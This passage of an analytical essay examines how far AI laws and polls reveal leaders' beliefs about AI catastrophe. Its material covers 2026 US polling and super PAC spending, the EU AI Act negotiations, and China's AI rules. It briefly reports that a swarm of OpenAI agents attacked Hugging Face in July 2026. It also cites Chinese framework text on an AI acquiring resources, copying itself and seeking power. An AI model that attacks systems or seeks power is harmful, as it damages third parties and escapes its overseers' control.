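The analyst can estimate a rough range for how many votes a politician could lose over AI. If one voter in a hundred switches from one candidate to the other because of AI, the gap between the two changes by two points. So AI could decide only very close races if the only people who would switch are those who name it as their top issue. But if a tenth of Pew's 44 per cent switched, all in the same direction, the gap would change by almost nine points, which would frighten most politicians.

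The lower figure may be nearer the truth, because people can dislike a policy and still vote for their party. CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Voters' concerns put pressure on a leader only if the leader's staff notice them. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Of those staff, 93 per cent named inflation and 6 per cent named AI and data centres. If a member of Congress supported an AI safety bill that spring, staff fear of voters was probably not the reason.

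If 80 per cent of the public supports AI rules but only 1 per cent names them as a priority, a president who is unconcerned about AI can safely ignore the issue. He can also sign a bill with little risk, since few voters would punish him for it. Public opinion of this kind puts little pressure on him either way, which leaves more room for donors, organised groups and his own views to influence the decision.

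### What people are afraid of

The ABC poll included separate questions about several dangers. The table shows how many Americans saw a high risk of each as AI grows.

| Danger | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

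A third of the public sees a high risk of AI ending humanity. That is a large share, but twice as many see a high risk to jobs, and a politician who wants to please the most voters will start with jobs. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 63 per cent said that AI hurt privacy and 56 per cent that it hurt job creation.

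Answers about catastrophe depend heavily on the question. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52 per cent of 1,004 registered voters polled from 28 February to 2 March were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans were more worried than average, at 58 per cent. In the ABC poll, Republicans were the least worried about extinction, at 24 per cent against 40 per cent of Democrats. An analyst would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which party was more worried, depending on which poll they saw. Perhaps losing control frightens conservatives in a way that extinction doesn't. Or Republicans may have changed their minds during the year, after President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax.

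Much of the visible anger in 2026 was about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* puts opposition at 49 per cent early in the year and 61 per cent by the summer, but the first figure comes from an Annenberg poll, so the rise may partly reflect a change of pollster. A Times/Siena poll of 8–13 September also found 61 per cent opposed, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). Pew found that 61 per cent of registered voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres in the voters' area, and only 8 per cent liked such leaders.

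Few of these people were thinking about runaway AI. Among opponents in the September Times/Siena poll, almost a third mentioned climate concerns, while 18 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI without a specific reason, including one who mentioned the film *The Terminator*. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 per cent of the answers, quality of life in 15, distrust of AI and its industry in 13, and utility bills in 10.

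In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, by the same researchers' count. Cato replies that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approvals or changed zoning rules. A foreign government would be mistaken to read these votes as a popular demand to slow frontier AI, even if a shortage of data centres eventually slowed it.

A law is weaker evidence of what a leader believes when it does what the public was pressing for. Suppose a president signs a bill that keeps data centres away from homes. Public anger is enough to explain that. Now suppose he signs a cap on the size of training runs. Public anger is a poor explanation for the cap, because a president who didn't fear AI could have satisfied most of the angry voters with the data-centre bill. When a law doesn't match what voters want, there is good reason to think that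 an unconcerned president would have refused to sign it.

The mismatch is sometimes smaller than it seems, because voters who distrust AI in general may reward a politician for any law with "AI" in its title. The Gallup question combines safety and data security, which suggests that many people don't separate these subjects.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack, on which OpenAI later published a technical report, was the best known of several AI-enabled hacks that year. NDTV Profit cites the hacks and the backlash against data centres as background to Americans' growing concern. By September, AI researchers were publicly warning of an existential threat and some executives were asking for AI development to slow down.

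It is hard to measure how much the hacks themselves changed public opinion. NBC's figures rose from 57 per cent in March to about 67 per cent in November, but the March question was about whether risks outweighed benefits, while the November question was about harm to society. The samples also differed, because the exit poll covered only voters. In the ABC poll, hacking was the danger most Americans rated as high, but the pollsters gave no figure from before July. The September Times/Siena poll was taken at the height of the warnings but included no questions about AI safety.

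The evidence on voters' priorities is clearer. AI was the top issue for 1 per cent of voters in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and for less than 1 per cent in September and October. So even if the incidents alarmed people, few made AI their top issue. Many people were already alarmed before the incidents, as the Fox poll on losing control shows.

The incidents could still have influenced leaders directly. A president receives much better information about an AI-enabled attack than the public does, and might have become frightened in July regardless of the polls. As in the earlier case of shared events, the public anger that followed is not separate evidence about his motives.

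### The money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First wants stricter regulation, and its backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation instead of state laws, and its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit gives the totals.

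| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races undecided |

The last row is weak evidence of a victory for the industry's side, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler add in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks largely stayed out of the general elections after spending heavily in primaries.

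Leading the Future's 85 per cent win rate is weak evidence that its money had an effect. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates had a 98 per cent chance of winning without any help, and the other eight had a 25 per cent chance. On average, 39.2 of the first group and 2 of the second would win, or about 41 in total, so the group could have matched its actual record by spending nothing. To show that the money had an effect, researchers would have to compare its candidates with similar ones who received none, or with forecasts made before the spending began.

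Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The network and a related group spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. These losses don't prove that voters rejected AI money, because Democrats were winning across the country that night, and about six in ten voters told CBS News that Trump was a factor in their vote for the House.

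The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. Gold describes one that Leading the Future used in late 2025 to support Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. It referred to investing in American technology to beat China but never directly mentioned AI. A voter who liked Gober after seeing it had not expressed a view about AI rules.

### Alex Bores and Byron Donalds

The fight over Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was more open. He ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, and Leading the Future's first advertisements against him attacked his support for regulating AI at the state level. The network contributed $8 million towards defeating him. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost in June.

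Bores lost even though his side's main group spent nearly twice as much as the other side's, so spending alone doesn't explain the result. The result also doesn't show that he lost because of his AI law, since primary voters choose between candidates for many reasons.

For the analyst, the effect on other legislators matters more than the seat. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, thinks Leading the Future was trying to frighten lawmakers out of supporting AI regulation. A threat like that can work without changing any election, and election results wouldn't show which bills legislators were too frightened to introduce. But the campaign against Bores also created problems for its funders. It mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million after a revolt by OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the investor whom critics had linked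 to Newsom's veto, said in October that he wouldn't give to Leading the Future again.

Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws did win House seats with Public First's help: Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. A legislator would find it hard to tell from all three careers whether sponsoring an AI law is politically dangerous.

Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida. Donalds then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed, and won. His case is evidence against the idea that donors dictate politicians' positions.

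The analyst might raise her estimate of his concern about AI a little, but other motives could fully explain his choice. By the time he took his position, the network had already spent the money, so he had less to lose by annoying it. Voters favored regulation, and a future governor has an obvious reason to want states to keep the power to make rules on any subject.

The evidence does support a weaker claim about money, that donations help donors get access to officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). An advocacy group asked congressional offices to meet with local supporters who had made political donations, and told a random subset of the offices that the visitors were donors. Those offices were three to four times as likely as the others to have a senior official attend. Donors who get such meetings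 can ask for small changes to a bill that voters are unlikely to notice.

### Do lawmakers follow voters or organised groups?

Individual cases can support almost any view of this question, so political scientists have looked for patterns across large numbers of policies. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) compared what the government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with what average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interests wanted. Once the study accounted for the other groups' wishes, average citizens seemed to have almost no influence of their own, while affluent citizens and business groups had a good deal.

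*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, gives analysts a reason not to ignore the polls. It reanalyzed the same data and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, which makes it very hard to tell which group the government followed on those. Where the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often.

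In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that across 39 policies, state governments did what a majority of their residents wanted only about half of the time, though they did better on prominent issues. Most Americans want AI rules but give the subject low priority, so this pattern suggests that a politician who is unconcerned about AI can often ignore that preference and stay in office.

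None of this research covers an industry that funds both sides of a policy dispute. Gilens and Page could ask whether business groups wanted a policy, but in 2026 people connected with Anthropic and with OpenAI were funding opposite campaigns. An analyst measuring "industry pressure" would therefore have to specify which side's pressure she meant. The two networks' combined spending pushed in no clear direction.

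Some people in Washington think voters now have more influence on Congress than the industry does. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told reporters that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of the industry's spending. Jacquez wants stricter rules, so he has an interest in saying this, but Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, agreed that her party's message about beating China had failed to persuade voters.

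### Congress after the election

After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, several of them promised action on AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said the new majority should make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey predicted that technology executives would receive many subpoenas. Representative Valerie Foushee, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, said she would regulate chatbots and demand federal transparency and technical standards. The newly elected members don't take their seats until January 2027, so they haven't yet had to vote on these proposals.

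The promises again cover a mix of subjects. Casar spoke of jobs, freedom and lives, and Cato expects Congress to agree most easily on specific issues such as privacy, chatbots and children's safety online. A bill on any of those issues would show that lawmakers had noticed the public's mood, but it would be very weak evidence that any of them feared a catastrophe.

A strict law on frontier AI would be much harder to pass. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, points out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. It also needs the signature of a president who has favoured light regulation. Opponents can kill a bill in just one chamber, or let it through after removing the parts they dislike.

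The analyst therefore needs to know how any future law was passed. If two thirds of each chamber override a veto, the law shows that pressure on Congress was strong and that the president resisted it. If a veto would have held but the president signs a strict bill anyway, she has to ask what he would have lost by refusing. Judging by the 2026 polling, he would probably have lost few votes, so his signature would be stronger evidence of what he believes than she might expect from the 80 per cent figure.

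## Who makes the rules in the European Union and China

An American president who signs a strict AI bill has at least chosen not to veto it, but no president or prime minister in the European Union can veto a law like the AI Act alone. Such a law therefore reveals little about what Europe's leaders believe. Xi Jinping could block any AI rule in China, but the rules Chinese regulators have made so far reveal much less about the beliefs of China's leaders than this power would suggest.

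### The AI Act and the governments that resisted it

Three institutions make EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a draft. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where national ministers sit, each adopt their own version, and negotiators then bargain over a common text. A rival would most want to know the beliefs of national leaders such as the French president and the German chancellor, who influence a law mainly through their ministers in the Council.

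The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal did not single out *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which companies build more specific products. Parliament added duties for developers of these models in the version it adopted in June 2023. Parliament's lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, from the Italian centre-left, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The people who wanted these duties were therefore members of the European Parliament, none of whom would decide how France or Germany behaved in an AI race.

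According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), negotiations were progressing until 9 November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy suddenly opposed regulating foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly left a technical meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Later that month, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described a joint paper in which the three governments proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. They said the alternative meant introducing untested norms, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The codes would have bound only the companies that signed up to them, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Under this plan, the law could still have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

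Company interests explain the change well. The German start-up Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral both built foundation models and feared excessive regulation. Fortune (2023) said the German government enthusiastically championed Aleph Alpha, whose funders included SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an ally of President Emmanuel Macron, led Mistral's lobbying. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, also blamed pressure from the two companies for the joint paper, and reported that AI experts had written to the German government in protest.

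The blog plainly disliked the proposal, and the three governments might have protected their national champions without any lobbying. With or without it, ministers had enough reason to resist the rules, whatever their leaders thought about catastrophe. President Dahl agreed with a bill but vetoed it because her donors hated it. Taking the joint paper as proof that Macron was unworried would be the same mistake as taking her veto as proof that she opposed the bill.

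### What the compromise kept

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament won binding duties, but the heaviest apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU.

| | Joint paper of the three governments | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers that sign a code of conduct | All developers of general-purpose models, with lighter duties for some open-source ones |
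| Where the heaviest duties begin | No such tier | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the law presumes to pose systemic risk |
| What those duties are | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it against cyberattack |
| Penalties | None at first | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, but Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's 2023 models were well below the European threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. This resembles what the three governments had asked for, except that the Commission can fine companies that breach the underlying duties.

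France, Germany and Italy could have blocked the law with the support of any other government, even Malta's. The Council approves such laws by a qualified majority, which means 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries together have almost half of the population, but the EU's treaties require at least four governments to block a law. Macron complained publicly a few days after the deal that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, yet in February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the text.

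That unanimous approval is poor evidence that the governments had changed their minds. The Act also covered facial recognition by police, software for hiring and much else, so a minister who disliked the chapter on general-purpose models had to accept it or be blamed for defeating the whole law after almost three years of work. Ministers from the EU's three largest countries therefore voted for rules on the most powerful models that their leaders had said they did not want.

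The law is weak evidence of what any one European leader believes, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the duties would have become law with probability 0.80 if the French president was concerned about an AI catastrophe and 0.70 if he wasn't. If an analyst initially put the probability that he was concerned at 0.30, the law would raise it to only 0.33. Now suppose a concerned president with a national champion to protect would oppose the duties with probability 0.60, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.80. His opposition would lower the analyst's estimate from 0.30 to 0.24. That change is modest, but it is twice as large as the one from the law, so an analyst studying a European leader should pay more attention to his government's position in the negotiations than to the final text.

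The EU later postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI built into regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

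Pressure is a simpler explanation than the one a foreign reader might reach, that Europe's leaders fear a catastrophe more than they fear biased hiring software. The high-risk duties affect a great many European employers, banks and manufacturers, who can all complain to their governments. The systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of developers, most of them foreign, so relaxing them would have pleased far fewer people at home.

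### How an AI rule comes about in China

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has traced the origins of China's early AI rules by looking for the people who first proposed each provision. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he calls the rulemaking process a "policy funnel". An event or new technology creates a problem, and Communist Party ideology and Xi's priorities determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue about solutions, and ministries turn some of these into rules. The order varies, and proposals often go back and forth between the stages.

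In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) found that most of the activity in making China's AI rules was in the last two stages, among people who debate and draft them. He rejects the common belief that the leadership created these rules by "top-down edicts", and two of his cases show why.

In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food delivery. The apps' algorithms set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The article, which drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists, spread quickly online and stirred public anger at the two largest delivery platforms. The following July, seven government agencies told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times. In August, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules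 on recommendation algorithms that included protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for those protections, which is unusually direct evidence of why a government wrote a rule.

China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but officials still respond to public anger. The Cyberspace Administration of China notices this anger early because it monitors and censors online discussion. Even while regulators were addressing delivery riders' complaints, police often detained the leaders of the riders' strikes.

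The other case concerns Tencent, which owns the app WeChat and a large entertainment business. By early 2020, officials had decided to regulate deepfakes, and Tencent had plans for AI-generated media. In a May 2020 report, its research institute proposed the more neutral term "deep synthesis" and warned against hasty regulation. Chinese state media had never used the term before the report. The CAC put it in the title of its draft rules in January 2022. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent had lobbied for this or officials had picked up the term on their own. The report may even have backfired on Tencent, because the regulators also adopted its broad definition, which covered AI-generated text and image enhancement as well as face-swapping.

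Outsiders such as riders and Tencent changed what went into the rules, but both rules exist because the party wanted to control information. Party officials had worried since 2017 that the news app Toutiao was weakening the party's control over what people read by letting algorithms choose stories. Deepfakes raised a similar worry about false information.

Ministries also compete over such rules. Sheehan says the CAC won the first round. It brought its concerns to the party's Central Committee, wrote the drafts, borrowed experts from other ministries' think tanks, and added those ministries as co-signatories at the end to secure their support. The science ministry, which had led on AI ethics, signed neither rule. But the CAC does not control all AI rulemaking. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules requiring universities, research institutes and companies to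 set up AI ethics committees, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. A foreign analyst could misread ten signatures on a rule as a sign of a united government, when some ministries may have been added to secure their support.

Scholars' influence is harder to judge. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe experts who created a national AI safety body themselves. But Geopolitechs argued the same year, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that much of the academic debate had limited influence on policy and that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules. The CAC drafted another binding rule within months, but scholars' proposals for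 a comprehensive AI law have still not led to one.

Xi sets priorities and can reject what he dislikes. He has intervened in detail elsewhere, such as by cancelling the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group and personally backing the "zero COVID" lockdowns. Sheehan looked for similar involvement in the AI rules and found no sign of it. State media had not described Xi as directing the rules, as they often do when he takes charge, and the rules did not take the uncompromising approach to difficult trade-offs that he tends to impose. This research covers rules made up to 2023, when AI mattered less to the leadership than it does now, so an analyst should repeat the check for each new rule.

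### What Xi and the Politburo have said

In October 2018, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the party, that China must ensure AI was safe, reliable and controllable. The word translated as "safe", *anquan*, can mean either safety from accidents or security against enemies. In April 2023, a Politburo meeting called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence and to preventing its risks. At another study session in April 2025, Xi called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. China's national emergency plan of that year listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

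Xi returned to the subject in July 2026 in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that authorities should pay close attention to its risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. It was his first time attending the conference in person, according to Vaid (2026) in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*.

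Xi's attendance suggests that AI had become a higher priority for him, but doesn't show which part of it mattered most to him. Daily News' *Xi offers four observations on AI development governanance* (2026) lists openness and innovation as his first point and risk as his second. The foreign guests also gave him a reason to present China as a responsible partner. His remarks to the Politburo are slightly better evidence of what he believes, because party officials treat them as instructions. However, the party publishes summaries of these sessions and knows that foreigners read them.

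In DigiChina's scholarly forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one contributor notes that controllability has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy but may refer to political control or cybersecurity, among other things. A party that intends to stay in power has reason to fear both an AI that escapes human control and one that helps citizens or foreigners escape the party's control. A rival who takes "control" to mean only human control of AI will overestimate how much Xi's fears resemble those of a Western AI safety researcher.

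The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was more explicit about his priorities in a September 2026 essay. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he described six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. He was worried about hostile uses of AI that could endanger China's institutions and ideology, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). His examples included deepfakes of senior officials, cyberattacks with American models, and espionage, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. A spy chief is likely to think about enemies, so his essay is a poor guide to what Xi thinks about accidents.

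At about the same time, Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI as fearmongering. This too is weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe about the risks than it seems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who was calling for a slower pace, had also backed restrictions on chip exports to China and wanted democracies to keep their lead. A Chinese leader who was terrified of AI could still reject advice from someone who wanted China to stay behind.

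### Frightening documents and modest rules

The clearest official Chinese discussion of catastrophe is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which experts first wrote under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. They said they could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. In the second version, a year later, they added that such an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the CAC's website referred to risks to human survival.

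In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) concluded that the framework was meant mainly for readers in China, although it had an official English translation and its first version had served a diplomatic initiative. Regulators released the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week, and the first had already led to Chinese technical standards. If the main audience was at home, the experts are more likely to have meant what they wrote. But the experts came from research laboratories, universities, government bodies and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, so the framework is evidence about China's AI policy community and only indirectly about Xi.

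It is also not binding, and the binding rules mostly deal with other matters. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for these rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser concerns. Companies must register algorithms that can influence public opinion, label AI-generated content, and keep chatbot output politically acceptable. A draft standard from October 2023 was precise about this, requiring more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts to be acceptable. No Chinese rule sets a comparable limit on how large a model a company may train.

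Officials have begun to close the gap. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The guidelines are much closer to the framework's concerns than a labelling rule is. But they demand little of the restraint that matters in a race, because a company can build better controls for its agents while training larger models as fast as it likes.

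Sheehan (2024) had already observed in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but remained entangled with geopolitical competition and technological progress. The contrast between the framework and the rules fits that description, and it also fits leaders who let experts voice concerns about safety but haven't made up their own minds.

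### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

China's rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services, such as virtual friends and romantic partners, took effect on 15 July 2026. The procedure used for California and New York gives a better idea of where these rules came from than calling them a crackdown on AI by Xi's government, as a foreign headline easily could.

The concern began partly abroad. After a teenager in Florida killed himself, his mother sued Character.ai, alleging that one of its characters had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Singer and Sheehan (2026) report in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that Chinese policy discussions often cited the case, although no incident in China had been as widely publicized. The experts behind the second safety framework added emotional dependence on AI to their list of risks in September 2025, and the CAC published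 draft rules on 27 December. Chinese regulators had limited children's time on video games for years, so they had a ready-made approach to addiction.

The draft caused heated debate in China's AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* Five agencies issued the final text on 10 April 2026. The table compares the two versions, using Singer and Sheehan's account of the draft and the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*.

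| | Draft (December 2025) | Final rules (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally | Only "continuous" emotional interaction; customer service, study and work tools are exempt |
| A user mentions suicide | A human must take over the conversation | The company must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' conversations | Only with each user's separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
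| Virtual partners for minors | Companion services allowed with a guardian's permission | Banned |
| AI that imitates an elderly user's relatives | Banned | No ban |
| Penalties | Mostly warnings and orders to correct problems | Also fines, suspension of services and limits on new users |

Regulators gave way mainly where the draft would have been expensive for companies. Singer and Sheehan had predicted in February that regulators would probably soften the consent requirement, since almost all the companies train their models on users' conversations and the CAC presumably knew how much the requirement would hurt China's competitiveness. The final rules on children, where strictness was popular and affected fewer products, were stricter than the draft.

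It is unclear who asked for each concession. Kieran Maynard's full list of the final signatories includes the state's economic planning agency and the industry ministry, which both have reasons to protect companies. The final text also has a new passage supporting innovation in algorithms and chips. These facts are consistent with the two bodies having bargained for changes, but the CAC could have softened its own draft after hearing from companies, as AI Safety in China had expected it to do for requirements that were hard to meet at scale.

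None of these accounts describes Xi as involved. He presumably approves of protecting children, but so does Gavin Newsom, who signed a Californian law on companion chatbots in October 2025. That law requires a reminder to take a break after three hours of continuous use, and the Chinese rules require one after two. Very different political systems produced similar rules because parents in both places were worried, or because officials expected them to be. An analyst can therefore learn little from such rules about whether a leader fears catastrophe.

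Observers abroad can nevertheless misread such a rule. The rules with the July deadline concern companions and role-playing characters, but Kieran Maynard notes that a phrase translated from Chinese coverage, "big Chinese models remove their agents", sounds like a retreat from autonomous AI. Part of the confusion comes from the translation. A hurried intelligence officer could have reported the phrase as evidence of Chinese restraint.

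### What the power to stop a rule can prove

The belief that a centralised state's rules express its leader's views has some basis. Sheehan himself thinks Chinese officials will make no decision that directly contradicts Xi's expressed wishes. A rule that survives must therefore be one Xi accepts, or at least hasn't objected to, but the AI Act's survival doesn't show the same about Macron. Xi also has no opposition party that could force him to act against his wishes.

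But the country's leader would let the companion rules pass whether or not he feared a catastrophe, because they calm parents and barely burden its best AI companies. The estimate of 0.30 therefore does not change. A popular rule in a one-party state can be as uninformative about a leader's beliefs as President Costa's signature, since concern for social stability puts pressure on the leader as an approaching election does on Costa.

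A burdensome rule would be stronger evidence of what Xi believes, if he had looked at it. Suppose a ministry proposed a strict cap on training runs and Xi, after examining it, was as likely to let it pass as the president under no pressure was to enact her licensing law. Enactment would then raise the estimate to 0.84, as it did for her. But busy leaders don't read every rule, and one that Xi never sees can pass whatever he thinks.

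| Chance that the leader examines the rule | Probability of enactment if concerned | Probability if not | Estimate (from 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.0975 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.40 |

Even a one-in-twenty chance that Xi never saw the rule lowers the estimate by eleven points. He would surely see a cap on training, because it would affect China's rivalry with the United States, but he might not see a standard for labels on AI-generated images. Jervis's point about observers who overestimate how centralised their rivals are is therefore most relevant to minor rules, which are also the most common.

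The absence of a rule can also be evidence of what a leader wants. In June 2023 China's State Council, roughly its cabinet, announced preparations for a comprehensive AI law. More than three years later, China still doesn't have one. Articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were not ripe, while a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. If Xi urgently wanted a strict law on frontier AI, he could probably have had it by now, so the delay is some evidence that he doesn't. The same delay in Europe would be almost no evidence of what Macron wants, because he can't order the Parliament to pass a bill.

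The delay is weaker evidence than it appears, because Chinese officials can restrain companies without a statute. For example, regulators turned chatbot registration from a simple filing into something close to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. If the leadership became alarmed about a training run, it could presumably tell the company to stop, and foreigners might never hear about it. A frightened leader might also avoid passing a public law because, as discussed earlier, a cap at home is dangerous if the rival carries on.

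Local officials in China may not enforce a rule once it is in force, which makes it harder to infer what national leaders believe. Provincial leaders gain from growth and prestige, and many see AI companies and data centres as assets to protect. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. If a province treated a limit on AI training in the same way, foreign intelligence agencies might find a large secret training run and conclude that Xi had never meant the rule, although he might have meant it and been disobeyed.

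### Brussels and Beijing compared

In the European Union, the passage of an AI rule reveals very little about what top leaders believe, and the passage of a stricter rule would reveal hardly more. The systemic-risk duties are among the most demanding frontier AI rules anywhere, yet three of the EU's most powerful leaders had tried to stop them from becoming law. A still stricter act would again show what a majority in Parliament wanted and what enough governments could tolerate.

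China's content, labeling and companion rules are almost no evidence of whether Xi fears a catastrophe, because officials had other reasons to make them and he had little reason to object. A burdensome, binding limit on China's own frontier developers would be much stronger evidence than a similar law in Europe, because Xi could have stopped it and would have had good reasons to. It would be stronger still if state media credited him with the idea before any public scare, and if officials enforced it against a company such as Alibaba or Huawei.

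## Finding evidence of what leaders themselves believe

The AI Act reveals little about Emmanuel Macron's beliefs, and China's chatbot rules reveal little about Xi Jinping's. To learn what leaders think, an analyst can also look at what they say, fund and refuse to do. Leaders face pressure in these choices too, but it explains some of them much better than others.

### Six kinds of evidence

The list runs from the evidence that pressure explains worst to the evidence that it explains best.

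1. Choices that cost a leader support among allies. The people she can least afford to lose want the opposite, so by the augmentation principle she probably has a strong reason of her own. An observer can go wrong by overlooking a second group of allies who wanted what she did.
2. Uses of executive discretion. A president who issues an order that no legislature asked for has chosen to act and chosen when. But her staff and outside experts probably wrote most of it, and she may have issued it to head off a stricter bill.
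3. Appointments and budgets. Money and senior posts are scarce, so a leader who gives them to AI safety has to take them from something else. She can also appoint a worried expert to quieten her critics and then ignore him.
4. Private remarks that someone later discloses. Voters aren't listening, so she has less reason to please them. She may still want to please whoever is in the room, and the person who leaks the remark usually has a purpose too. Archives are more reliable, but governments open them decades too late for an AI race.
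5. Consistency when opinion shifts. A leader who holds the same position before and after the polls turn probably isn't following the polls. She might be following a donor who hasn't changed his mind.
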